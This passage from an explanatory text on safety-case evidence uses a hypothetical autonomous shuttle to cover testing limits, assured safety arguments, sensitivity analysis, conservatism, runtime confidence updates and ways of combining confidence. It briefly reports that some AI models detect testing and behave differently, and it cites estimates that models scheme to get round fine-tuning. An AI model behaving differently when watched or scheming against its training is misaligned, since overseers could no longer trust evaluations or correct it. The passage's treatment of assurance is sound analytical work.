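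Jackson quotes a report that makes the same point about testing. NASA engineers investigating unintended acceleration in cars used several tools on the software of a 2005 Toyota Camry and found no evidence of a problem. They warned that some faults may remain after any realistic amount of testing and analysis. They also reported that the code relied on a single large memory space, so they could not analyse it automatically and had to inspect it slowly by hand. This fits Jackson's advice that the safety case should determine the design, because a developer who wants direct evidence has to build a product that people can analyse.

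### What process evidence can add to testing

Process evidence can reduce the amount of testing a reviewer needs, by an amount that depends on how well it separates safe products from unsafe ones. Suppose a reviewer believes that the shuttle hits either 0.5 or 5 pedestrians per million hours, and starts out thinking the two equally likely. Each million hit-free hours multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by e^4.5, or about 90. To be 95 per cent sure of the lower rate, the reviewer needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes ln(19) / 4.5 million hours. Now suppose that an auditor also confirms that the developer followed a demanding process:

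| Who would pass the audit, in the reviewer's opinion | Odds after a pass | Hit-free hours still needed |
|---|---|---|
| No audit takes place | 1 to 1 | 654,000 |
| 90% of developers of safe shuttles, 60% of developers of unsafe ones | 1.5 to 1 | 564,000 |
| 90% of developers of safe shuttles, 10% of developers of unsafe ones | 9 to 1 | 166,000 |

(All three figures are well below 3 million partly because this reviewer has ruled out every rate between 0.5 and 5. A shuttle that is only slightly over the limit is much harder to detect.)

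Jackson's "minimal credibility" fits an audit that 60 per cent of the developers of unsafe shuttles would pass, while a defender of process evidence needs an audit that few of them would pass. Deciding between these views would require records of the in-service performance of systems developed by different processes, and Weaver and colleagues explain why such records are scarce. Jackson's pessimistic view is plausible for any process that nearly every developer follows before approaching a regulator, but even then a failed audit would be informative. If 10 per cent of developers of safe shuttles and 40 per cent of developers of unsafe ones fail the audit, a failure moves even odds to 4 to 1 against the shuttle being safe, a bigger change than a pass would bring.

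The dispute matters much less when the claim allows frequent failures. A developer can support a limit of one failure per thousand hours with only 3,000 hours of failure-free testing, and a developer who can run that test has little reason to argue from the development process.

### Direct and backing evidence

Process evidence is easier to defend when it supports other evidence and not the safety claim itself. Weaver and colleagues sort evidence about software by the job it does:

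- Direct evidence shows that the software meets a safety goal. An example is an analysis of the longest time that a program can take to run, if the goal is that it always responds in time.
- Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is sound, for instance that competent people did the analysis and that its results apply to the system as delivered.
- Reinforcement evidence lets the developer extend the direct evidence to a stricter goal than it could support alone. An example is the safety record of systems already in service.

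They give direct evidence the most weight but normally want backing evidence too for every goal at the bottom of the argument. They ask for reinforcement only when the direct and backing evidence together carry too little weight. Reinforcement could help with the 3 million hours, since a hundred similar shuttles elsewhere, each running 4,000 hours a year, would reach that total in seven and a half years. The reviewer would then have to judge how relevant those shuttles' record is, since they may run on quieter streets or with other software.

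Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, describe guidance for British defence projects that gives process evidence a similar role (SoBP stands for "Standard of Best Practice"). A developer must show that the software and the development process have the basic qualities a reader needs to trust the evidence, including proper version control and the absence of elementary errors such as division by zero. The developer must also show separately that the software satisfies each safety requirement.

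Hawkins and Kelly work out what backing evidence an item needs by asking how the work that produced it could have gone wrong. They borrow a technique from hazard analysis, in which engineers apply prompts such as "less" and "as well as" to each part of a process. For a set of functional tests, "less" applied to the people suggests testers who are not competent enough, and "as well as" suggests developers who also test their own work. "Other than", applied to the test cases, suggests that somebody defined the required output incorrectly, so that faulty software passes. The developer then looks for evidence that none of this happened.

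The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), known as Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4, required contractors to provide compelling evidence, and objective evidence where possible. The evidence had to be diverse enough that an error in one item would not compromise the whole argument. Riskier, more complex or less familiar systems needed more and better evidence. Contractors also had to collect data from the system in use and investigate anything that might refute the safety case, which helps show when old evidence is no longer relevant.

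Issue 4 is no longer in force. The current edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, dated 14 October 2023, consists of requirements (Part 1 Issue 8) and guidance (Part 2 Issue 6). The guidance has annexes on adopting open standards as an acceptable means of compliance. These standards include IEC 61508, which Jackson used as an example of delegation, so following it still has a recognised place in British defence work. In civil aviation, the UK's software rules for air traffic services, known as SW01, separate direct from backing evidence. According to AdaCore's *CAP670 / SW01*, they leave the developer to decide how to produce the evidence and argue that it is adequate.

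No single ranking of evidence suits every claim. Hawkins and Kelly compare what four types of evidence can do for a given claim. Testing can show that software gives the required output in every case tried, but untried cases may differ. Hawkins and Kelly give testing no role in supporting the claim that a detailed design correctly captures the requirements above it. Analysis can support that claim if its model is accurate, and so can manual review, although reviews are subjective and another team might reach a different result. A rule that always ranked test results above reviews would therefore be wrong for this claim. Field experience may reveal errors that the other methods missed, but it cannot guarantee that every relevant error has appeared, and the earlier setting may have differed from the new one.

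### Assured safety arguments

GSN uses the same arrow for evidence that supports a claim directly and for evidence that only makes other evidence more believable. In the shuttle's case, a fault tree for the door interlock and an audit of the interlock's supplier both appear under G4. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, blame such mixing for long, rambling safety cases. Safety case writers include anything that might be relevant to safety, sometimes "just in case", and the reader loses track of how each item relates to a risk. In 2011 Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed the assured safety argument, which has two separate parts.

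One part, the safety argument, may make claims only about the system, its components or their properties, and everything in it must have a direct role in the causal chain leading to a hazard. Test reports and other documents may appear only as evidence or context. The other part, the confidence argument, gives the reasons for believing the safety argument.

The author connects the two at assurance claim points, which are black rectangles on the links of the GSN diagram. Each marks the author's assertion that some sub-claims are enough to support a claim, that an item of context is appropriate, or that an item of evidence supports a claim. The author must give grounds for each assertion, identify what remains uncertain, and argue that this uncertainty is acceptable. For evidence, the author does this separately for its trustworthiness and its appropriateness to the claim. Hawkins and colleagues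 consider appropriateness harder to argue than trustworthiness.

Their worked example is an insulin pump whose safety argument refers to a design document. The confidence argument covers whether the word processor could have corrupted the document, whether the author cited the right version, and whether a patient might have altered the pump so that it no longer matches the document. Corruption is acceptable as a residual doubt because nobody has reported such a fault in the word processor and because tests of the actual pump would reveal a discrepancy. Since the confidence argument deals with these doubts, the argument about the hazards doesn't have to mention word processors.

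In the shuttle's case, the developer would have to remove the supplier's audit from the safety argument, since it is not a claim about the interlock. The developer could attach it to the link between G4 and the fault tree instead, but would have to explain why the supplier's process is a reason to trust the fault tree's failure rates. If the developer cannot explain this, the audit probably lengthened the argument without increasing confidence in it.

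Hawkins and colleagues report that the split makes arguments clearer and the core safety argument smaller, but they base this on preliminary experience, not a controlled comparison. The working group has since added claim points and confidence arguments to GSN as an extension.

A critic could object that reviewers may miss the link between the two arguments. Suppose the interlock's failure rates come from an older model with a different latch. An author who follows the method will record the difference in the confidence argument. But a reviewer who reads only the safety argument will see a claim, a fault tree and a small black rectangle, and may find this tidy diagram more convincing than a messier one that mentioned the latch.

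The confidence argument can also grow very large. With the audit removed, the shuttle's small diagram has seven links that need a claim point: four to evidence, two to the context and the assumption, and one from the sub-claims to the top claim. If the developer follows the published patterns in full, each link to evidence or context needs six supporting claims and the remaining link needs three, for a total of 39. Hawkins and colleagues accept that developers of large cases may have to leave some assertions out, and suggest prioritizing those behind the most important reductions in risk. They also want the developer to check whether several lines of argument share the same uncertainty, which a reviewer opening one rectangle at a time could easily miss.

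The claim points do record the link, so whether the objection succeeds depends on whether reviewers notice the link. A developer could make it harder to overlook by writing the largest remaining doubt beside each rectangle. A note such as "Failure rates from older latch" would take up little room.

### Benchmark scores and simulations as proxies

Developers of AI systems often use results on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to argue how a system will behave in use. Suppose the shuttle's developer has a language model read reports of near misses, and claims that it overlooks at most 10 per cent of the serious ones. The model scores 95 per cent on a public test of reading comprehension. This score is relevant because the task requires reading, but it is very indirect evidence for the claim. The test consists of clear passages with one right answer, while the reports are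 hurried notes by drivers who leave things out. The developer cannot calculate from the score what share of serious reports the model would overlook.

The developer could instead test the model on 200 old reports that engineers have already judged serious. If the model misses 12 of them, its measured miss rate is 6 per cent. A model with a true miss rate of 10 per cent would have only about a 3 per cent chance of doing that well, so the result supports the claim well if the old reports resemble future ones. This test takes an afternoon, while testing the claim about hits would take 3 million hours, because the developer can tolerate a far higher rate of missed reports than of hits.

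The result may not stay relevant for long. If the supplier updates the model or the developer rewrites its instructions, the 12 errors will have come from a system that is no longer in use. The developer can run the 200 reports again, but if engineers have been adjusting the instructions to do well on those same reports, the new score will overstate how well the model handles others. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so any test is weaker evidence of how they behave in normal use. A more direct check is to have engineers read a random sample of the reports that the model has dismissed in service.

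Simulation raises the same problem. The shuttle's 20 hits in 50 million hours are direct evidence only about a simulated shuttle among simulated pedestrians. Hawkins and Kelly suggest that when data do not come from the real system, the developer can provide a backing argument that the data represent that system well enough. That argument could be based on a validation study, in which engineers predict something with the simulator and then measure it in reality.

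Hits are too rare to use for this, so the developer might compare emergency stops instead. Suppose the simulator predicts 50 stops in 1,000 hours of driving and the real shuttle makes 54. The two figures agree, since chance alone would typically move the count by about 7. But over a million hours, the simulator predicts 50,000 stops and only 0.4 hits, or one hit for every 125,000 stops. A study of 54 stops therefore supports the simulator's prediction about stops but barely tests its predicted ratio of hits to stops.

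The developer can test part of that step by also recording how close the shuttle came to the pedestrian each time. If the real shuttle stops within 30 centimetres of somebody ten times and the simulated one does so twice, the simulator probably underestimates hits as well, even though it predicted the total number of stops correctly. The totals can also match by luck if the simulator predicts too many stops outside the library and too few by the bus shelter, so the engineers should compare the figures for each place.

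Anyone checking the shuttle simulator against real journeys should use journeys that played no part in setting it up, and decide beforehand how large a disagreement would count against it. Otherwise, if the real shuttle makes 70 emergency stops, somebody may adjust the simulator until it predicts 70 and then cite the agreement as evidence.

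## Robustness to changes in the premises

If a validation study shows that the shuttle's simulator predicts too few hits, the shuttle may still meet its limit, provided the developer's estimate was far enough below the limit to allow for the error. A wide margin makes an argument more robust, but the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group adds that meeting a limit narrowly on pessimistic assumptions may be more persuasive than meeting it easily on optimistic ones.

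(Regulators sometimes use the word differently. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, asks for "robust" safety cases, meaning ones that apply sound principles such as having several layers of protection.)

### Margins and pessimistic assumptions

Two shuttle developers might each claim at most one pedestrian hit per million hours. The first estimates a rate of 0.9, assuming that no pedestrian jumps out of the way, and the second estimates 0.3, assuming that four in five do. If only one in five do, the second shuttle's rate is four times the estimate, or 1.2, and its claim is false. The same discovery would lower the estimate for the first shuttle. A reviewer therefore needs to know how the developer chose the inputs as well as how large the margin is.

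Nuclear engineers call pessimistic assumptions "conservative". The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for the British nuclear industry, describes an analyst who calculates a radiation dose of 19 units from very conservative assumptions, just below a threshold of 20. The guide advises using 19 without adding a further safety margin, because the real dose is more likely to be about 1.9 or even 0.19.

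If a calculation multiplies three inputs that are each ten times worse than the best estimate, the result is 1,000 times worse. One nuclear operator found that its worst-case doses were about 200 times its best-estimate doses, and the best estimates already contained many conservative assumptions.

Too much pessimism can make a system less safe. The Safety Case Forum describes a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid that designers fitted with four cooling coils. These cooled the liquid too much, so the operators shut down two of them. A disused coil could then have leaked and filled with radioactive liquid, which would have flowed out of the shielding when somebody restarted the coil. A later safety review found the problem before anything happened.

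A less pessimistic input can be more robust than the most pessimistic one. In the guide's example of 10,000 consignments of waste, the average activity is 0.3 gigabecquerels and the highest so far is 29. If the safety case relies on 29 as the maximum, one consignment above that makes the premise false. Nine in ten consignments do not exceed 2.0, which is more than six times the average and would probably stay above the average even if later waste were more radioactive. An author who uses 2.0 has to deal with the few highly radioactive consignments separately.

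### Changing a premise's value

A reviewer can test robustness by changing the value of a premise, removing the premise, or asking what would happen if the system or its surroundings changed. An argument can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

Suppose the developer fits the shuttle with a backup stop, a laser scanner in the bumper that applies the brakes if the main detector misses somebody. The shuttle needs to brake for a pedestrian 0.1 times an hour. The detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the backup fails 5 times in 1,000. The expected rate of hits is:

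```
0.1 per hour × 0.001 × 0.005  =  0.5 per million hours
```

Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the detector and the backup fail independently. If they do, doubling the detector's miss rate to 2 in 1,000 brings the result to exactly 1, the limit in the top claim. Doubling either of the other inputs would have the same effect, but the developer may not be equally sure of all three. A sensitivity analysis recalculates the result over the plausible range of each input:

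| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Hits per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need to brake | 0.1 per hour | 0.08 to 0.15 | 0.4 to 0.75 |
| Detector misses | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 to 2 in 1,000 | 0.25 to 1.0 |
| Backup fails | 5 in 1,000 | 4 to 6 in 1,000 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

Analysts often draw these ranges as a tornado diagram, a set of horizontal bars with the longest at the top. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) describes a proposal to do this for whole safety arguments. Here the detector has the longest bar, so testing it further would be more useful than further testing the backup.

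The developer can also use the margin to decide in advance which changes matter. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Maintenance of Systems and Safety Cases*, Jaradat and Bate use the spare room in a fault tree's failure probabilities to calculate how much change a system can tolerate, and record what engineers must check again when something changes. They demonstrate this on an aircraft's wheel brakes. For the shuttle, the developer might record that engineers must reopen the case if the detector misses more than 2 pedestrians in 1,000. But all changes use up the same margin, so if the campus gets busier and the shuttle has to brake 0.15 times an hour, the detector can miss no more than 1.3 in 1,000.

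This calculation responds smoothly to small changes, but in some systems a small change can have a large effect, which nuclear engineers call a cliff edge. The Safety Case Forum's example is a tsunami slightly higher than the wall meant to stop it. The shuttle has a cliff edge too if the backup scanner has a range of 5 metres and the shuttle needs 4.5 metres to stop. Adding 10 per cent to the stopping distance would make no difference, but adding 20 per cent would make the backup nearly useless.

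### Removing a premise

Without the backup, every pedestrian the detector misses is hit, so the rate rises to 0.1 × 0.001 per hour, or 100 hits per million hours. That is 100 times the limit, although with the backup the argument would still hold if any input doubled.

If somebody discovers that the engineers tested the wrong scanner, the developer loses the evidence for the backup, but the scanner on the shuttle may still work perfectly. The true rate could then be anything from 0 to 100 hits per million hours, and the developer can no longer support a claim of 1.

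The three inputs give linked support, so the conclusion needs all of them. Convergent support behaves differently. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* illustrates this with a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The safety case claims that the computer responds within 5 seconds. Analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then find a flaw in the analysis tool.

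The tests still support the claim. They may not have triggered the slowest path through the code, but the gap between 2.4 and 5 seconds leaves some room for that. Kelly and McDermid say the developer could accept the loss, though the remaining argument would be weaker, and they think rerunning the analysis with a corrected tool is probably best. If the rerun gives a worst case of 2.9 seconds, the developer has to change the sub-claim but not the 5-second claim above it. Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a car's crumple zone.

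A margin helps when a premise is somewhat wrong. A second line of support helps when a premise fails completely, unless the same error removes both lines. The shuttle's braking calculation has a margin of two and no second line of support.

### Tracing a change through the argument

Changes to a system or its surroundings are harder to test because one change can affect many premises. For example, a new version of an AI model may have capabilities that undermine several claims about the old one. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat add in *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate the Maintenance of Safety Cases* that changes often come years after a system enters service, when developers may find it hard to tell which parts of the argument a change affects.

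Kelly and McDermid propose a procedure with five steps. Suppose the university wants to raise the shuttle's top speed from 20 to 25 km/h:

1. The developer recognises that the change challenges the safety case.
2. The developer finds the challenged element in the GSN diagram. Here it is context C1, which gives the top speed as 20 km/h.
3. The developer traces the damage. A challenge to evidence or a claim spreads up to whatever it supports, and it also calls into question the items below it and its context. A challenge to context spreads to the claim it belongs to and everything underneath. C1 belongs to the top claim, so the whole diagram is suspect.
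4. The developer decides how to recover, by weakening the claim, restricting the context or finding more evidence.
5. The developer repairs the argument from the highest damaged claim down to the evidence.

The tracing rules deliberately flag everything the change might affect, and an engineer then has to decide what it really affects. The door interlock works while the shuttle is standing still, so its fault tree remains valid. The simulation and the track trials need repeating at the higher speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it rises from 4.5 metres to about 7, while the scanner's range is still only 5. The backup would nearly always act too late, and the expected rate would be close to 100 hits per million hours. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reasons for leaving an item alone, because wrongly doing so can hide the consequences of a change.

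A repair can also create new problems. A scanner with a longer range would restore the backup, but it might also make the vehicle brake hard for bushes beside the road and throw passengers out of their seats. The developer would have to trace the effects of that change too.

Recognising a challenge to a safety case can be the hardest part of dealing with it. In Kelly and McDermid's example, train drivers hear a warning buzzer so often that they learn to cancel it without thinking. The safety case assumed that drivers would respond to the buzzer, and that assumption no longer holds, even though nobody has altered the train or its documents.

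### Changing several premises at once

The sensitivity analysis changed one input at a time, and the shuttle never exceeded its limit. With all three inputs at the bad ends of their ranges, the rate is 1.8 hits per million hours. Increasing each input by only 26 per cent would reach the limit, because 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is about 2.

Inputs often get worse together. In fog, pedestrians may step out more often because they can't see the shuttle, and both the detector and the scanner may work less well. The assumption of independence is also fragile. If 1 in 200 of the detector's misses has a cause that also disables the backup, the backup fails about 10 of every 1,000 times the shuttle needs it. This doubles the rate, bringing it to the limit.

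A GSN diagram makes such combinations hard to find because it does not show links between items of evidence in different branches. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025, *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*) began working on this problem when, after a safety case was finished, somebody found that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, which cast doubt on every test that had used it.

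An example safety case for a train controller contains 105 claims, strategies and items of evidence. Each item of evidence comes with details such as who produced it, who approved it and when, and what equipment they used. A program searched these details for suspicious patterns. It found that an invented reviewer, Jane Green, had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports. When the program reduced the confidence assigned to all her approvals together, confidence in the top claim fell by 68 per cent.

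The 68 per cent figure depends on confidence levels that Hobbs and colleagues chose for an artificial example, so it is not an estimate for real projects. The example does show why testing one report at a time can mislead, since each report may matter little even if the person who approved it matters a great deal. Hobbs and colleagues also admit that the check is easy to evade, because a reviewer who doesn't want to read a report can wait two days and then approve it.

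### Arguing about what happens when assumptions fail

Some premises describe surroundings that nobody can fully control. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, suggest arguing separately that the system is safe if its assumptions hold and that it stays safe if they don't. The author also has to judge how likely the assumptions are to hold. If *A* means that they do, the law of total probability combines these judgements:

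```
P(safe) = P(A) × P(safe | A) + P(not A) × P(safe | not A)
```

Their example is a program that recognises construction signs so that a car can hand control back to its driver on a highway. They assume that the camera works and the weather stays within the specification, and put the probability of this at 91 per cent. When the assumptions hold, the program recognises about 98 per cent of the signs (500 of 510 in tests). They have no information on whether the car would notice a violated assumption and switch the function off.

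The formula gives 94 per cent if the car has an even chance of coping with a violation, and 89 per cent if it never copes. But Herd and colleagues report an expected value of 98 per cent, as if the assumptions could not fail. They use subjective logic, a method that records separately how much of a judgement has no evidence behind it. Where there is no evidence, the calculation substitutes a default, which here is about 98 per cent. The missing information affects only the lower end of their 95 per cent interval, which is 89.6 per cent. A reviewer who looked only at the expected value would not see that half of the argument has no evidence.

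Separating the claims is still useful. For instance, the shuttle's calculation assumes clean cameras. If the cameras are clean for 95 per cent of the operating hours and the shuttle hits 0.5 pedestrians per million hours during that time, then by the same weighted average as for the night, it can hit at most 10.5 per million hours while they are dirty and still meet its overall limit. The developer then has a specific claim to support, perhaps by fitting a sensor that stops the shuttle when a lens is dirty.

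### A large margin in a wrong model

A developer could respond to all these worries by building a much larger margin. Suppose a better detector and a better backup cut the calculated rate to 0.001 hits per million hours, a thousandth of the limit. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on estimating the risk of catastrophes, points out that such a calculation gives the probability of the event only if the argument behind it is sound. The chance that the argument is flawed can matter far more than the calculated risk.

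Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the shuttle's calculation is badly wrong, and that the true rate would then be 100 hits per million hours. The reviewer should expect:

```
0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 100  ≈  0.1 per million hours
```

The expected rate is 100 times the calculated rate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the detector ten times better would hardly change it. If the chance of a bad mistake were 1 in 100, the expected rate would be at the limit.

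Both the chance of a mistake and the rate of 100 are guesses. *Probing the Improbable* accepts that accurate values are rarely available, but holds that even crude ones can change how we look at a calculated risk. It also accepts that no argument can fully allow for its own flaws, since that would take a further argument, which could be flawed too. Once the calculated rate is far below what a mistake could contribute, the developer should stop improving it and look for mistakes, ideally with evidence that does not depend on the same model.

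### Updating a safety case from operating data

Developers usually write the first safety case before the system has operated, so it rests partly on predictions. Kelly and McDermid think experience will almost inevitably require changes to it. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) want developers of automated vehicles to write the argument alongside the design from the start, and to keep monitoring and updating it after the vehicles enter service. In their experience, the car industry widely treats the argument as something to finish at the end.

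A developer can connect a claim to operating data with a safety performance indicator, which is a measurement with a threshold that signals when the claim may be false. Hits are too rare to be a useful indicator for the shuttle. A better one is how often the backup has to step in, which should be about once in 10,000 hours. If it steps in four times in the first 10,000 hours, the detector is probably worse than the developer thought, because the chance of four or more is only about 2 per cent at the estimated miss rate. If it never steps in during those hours, that is weaker evidence that the detector is as good as the developer thought, because a detector that misses twice as many pedestrians would still have a 14 per cent chance of the same result.

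Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) build this asymmetry into a rule in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. Confidence in a claim rises slowly while the indicator stays within its threshold and falls as soon as the indicator crosses it. They tried the rule in a driving simulator on a program that detects traffic cones at roadworks. Before the simulation, the program had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or about 96 per cent. A monitor then examined the video ten frames at a time and counted a violation whenever the program missed at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. Confidence dropped and then slowly recovered in one scene where the program missed several cones, probably because something blocked its view.

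The rule deliberately departs from Bayes' theorem to make the penalty immediate, so a reviewer should not read the result as an ordinary probability. The experiment also leaves some practical problems:

- The monitor counts a frame with no cones in it as a success, so confidence in cone detection can rise on an empty road.
- The method treats successive groups of frames as independent, although they may show almost the same scene. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues plan to relax this assumption.
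- The simulator knows where every cone is. A real car does not know which cones it has missed, and would need another source of information, such as a second sensor or a person checking recordings.

Larger systems bring further problems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists too much operating data, the difficulty of revising arguments automatically when an AI system's behaviour changes, and a lack of common standards and tools. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that methods for updating arguments during operation are generally only weakly linked to the verification engineers did during design. A developer might therefore lower their confidence in a claim without knowing which original proofs or tests to repeat.

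Somebody also has to decide what to do when confidence falls. Diemert notes that the response may simply be to take the system out of service, but this may not be acceptable if people depend on it. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest acting only when a drop persists for a set time or number of observations, so that the operator does not keep switching the system off and on. That could work for a cone detector that produces a result for every frame of video. But a single shuttle running 4,000 hours a year should need its backup only once in two and a half years, so its operator would have to investigate after the first few events.

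## Combining the criteria into a level of confidence

The shuttle's reviewers might report that the evidence covers everything except operation at night, that the simulation and the road tests share some data, that the evidence about the brakes is direct, and that the margin is a factor of two. The regulator has to turn these findings into one decision. Averaging a mark out of five for each criterion could mislead the regulator, because a case with full marks on five criteria and zero for coverage would still average 4.2, even if the part without evidence were the most dangerous.

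### How weaknesses interact

Averaging also ignores the way that one fault can make another worse. Menon and colleagues, who distinguished scope from coverage, judge evidence qualitatively and point out that untrustworthy evidence that also lacks independence is worse than evidence with either fault alone. The formula for the chance that two methods both mislead shows why. Suppose that when a claim is false, a careful method misleads 1 per cent of the time and a careless one 10 per cent:

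| Chance that both methods mislead | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful methods | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Two careless methods | 1% | 3.7% |

Carelessness alone adds about 1 percentage point and dependence alone adds 0.3, but together they add 3.7. An independent second method catches most of a careless method's mistakes, and dependence does little harm when mistakes are rare. When the methods are careless and dependent, mistakes are common and the second method often repeats them.

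Menon and colleagues also warn that a reviewer can count one strength twice. For example, the shuttle's reviewers might credit the road tests under dependence because they are a separate line of support, and again under robustness because G2 would still hold without the simulation, although these are the same advantage. A reviewer could also count a margin twice, using most of the shuttle's margin to excuse unlisted hazards and later using it again to excuse an optimistic simulator.

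Counting resolved doubts, as Goodenough and colleagues do when they score an argument 4|6 for resolving four of six doubts, also has problems. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, traces these scores to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. Cohen ordered the tests for a type of hypothesis, starting with the ones most likely to refute it, and made each test include all the earlier ones. A score of 4|6 meant that a hypothesis had passed the fourth of six tests, and so the first three too. Cohen insisted that such scores were only ranks, so 5|6 is better than 4|6, but one can't say by how much, and adding or averaging the scores makes no sense. The doubts in a safety case usually have no such order, so a team could score 4|6 by eliminating four trivial doubts and leaving two serious ones.

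### Multiplying confidence or adding up doubts

If a reviewer can say how likely each premise is to be true, they can calculate how likely it is that all of them are true. Bloomfield and Rushby offer two rules for this, both for linked support, where the conclusion needs every premise.

The product rule multiplies the probabilities of the premises, which is correct if they are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule does not need independence. It starts from the chance that at least one premise is false, which cannot be more than the sum of the separate chances, because the sum counts a case in which two premises are false twice. If premise *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and doubt *d*ᵢ = 1 − *p*ᵢ, the rules are:

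```
Product:        P(all true) = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ
Sum of doubts:  P(all true) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + ... + dₙ)
```

Suppose an argument has seven premises, all equally probable, and the regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that all seven are true:

```
Product:        p⁷ = 0.95        so  p = 0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927
Sum of doubts:  1 − 7d = 0.95    so  d = 0.05 / 7 = 0.0071  and  p = 0.9929
```

Either way, each premise needs a probability of about 99.3 per cent. The rules nearly agree because two premises are hardly ever false together when each is very likely to be true. They differ more when the doubts are larger. If each of the seven premises has a probability of 90 per cent, the result depends on how the doubts are related:

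| How the doubts are related | Chance that all seven premises are true |
|---|---|
| No two premises can be false together | 30% (the sum-of-doubts minimum) |
| Independent | 48% (the product rule) |
| All seven are true or false together | 90% |

Dependence therefore helps here, although dependence between the simulation and the road tests did harm. When a claim needs every premise to be true, errors that occur together undermine it less often than the same number of errors occurring separately. A reviewer needs to know which kind of support an argument uses before deciding whether dependence counts against it.

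Both rules penalise long arguments. If a safety case has 400 items of evidence, all of them necessary, and the total has to reach 95 per cent, the doubt about each item can be only about 1 in 8,000. An author can also get a higher total by leaving things out. Suppose the shuttle's three sub-claims each have a probability of 98 per cent, which gives a product of 94 per cent. If the author then adds the side-claim that unlisted hazards stay within their allowance, and gives it 90 per cent, the argument is better but the total falls to 85 per cent, because the first calculation left out the doubt about unlisted hazards.

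### Seven premises from a cyber-misuse case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to part of a safety case about people using an AI model for cyberattacks. The claim is that the developer would detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Its three sub-claims allow one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. Each sub-claim needs evidence and a side-claim, such as that a rehearsal of the shutdown resembled a real emergency. A further side-claim, that no delays occur between the three stages, brings the total to seven premises.

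Barrett and colleagues gave the premises invented probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. The product rule gives 17 per cent confidence in the claim. The doubts add up to 150 per cent, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives a minimum of −50 per cent, which they treat as zero. A minimum of zero is compatible with any level of confidence, so it does not show that the claim is false.

They then calculated that 95 per cent confidence would require 99.3 per cent confidence in each premise, which they considered extremely hard to achieve for claims about how people will behave in a crisis. The full safety case would be much larger, and 95 per cent may be too low for a system that could cause great harm.

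Barrett and colleagues say that both calculations assume independence, but the sum-of-doubts minimum holds whether or not the doubts are independent. They add that the premises are probably not independent, because the same people and budget may support all three stages. If an overworked team tends to be slow at everything, the product rule's 17 per cent is too low.

### A panel of language models

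The rules need starting probabilities, and for many premises these can only come from somebody's judgement. The Delphi method is an established way to collect judgements, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They gave each instance one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to instances whose estimates were consistent from round to round.

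To test the method, the panel was given 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. This is impressive because the humans had months more news to draw on. But good calibration does not require much knowledge. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered "40 per cent" every time would be perfectly calibrated without knowing which events were more likely. The panel's probabilities were in fact less extreme than the humans'.

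Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters for the cyber-misuse case. It gave a probability of 67 per cent that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down, 69 per cent that serious attacks may stay undisclosed, and 19 per cent that models scheme to get round fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the estimates typically varied by 4 to 7 points. Barrett and colleagues value this repeatability because it lets an outside reviewer check the result. However, 50 copies of one model are likely to share its errors, whatever roles they play. The panel also put seven of the eight defeaters between 62 and 73 per cent, so its estimates hardly help a developer decide which of those seven matters most. For now, Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts, perhaps with help from language models.

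### Doubt about an inference

The product and sum-of-doubts rules treat doubt about a step in the argument as doubt about an additional premise. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's requirement that the reasoning be deductive. Other methods represent doubt about the step itself.

In a Bayesian network, the analyst states how likely the conclusion is if the premise is true and how likely it is if the premise is false. Suppose a reviewer is 90 per cent sure that the shuttle's simulator is realistic. If it is, they give G2 a probability of 95 per cent, and if not, 30 per cent. The probability of G2 is then:

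```
0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30  =  0.885
```

When the premise is true, the remaining 5 per cent is the doubt about the inference. This approach can represent dependence and alternative lines of support, but it needs many judgements. Three premises can be true or false in eight combinations, and the analyst has to give the conclusion a probability for each combination or choose a formula to calculate them.

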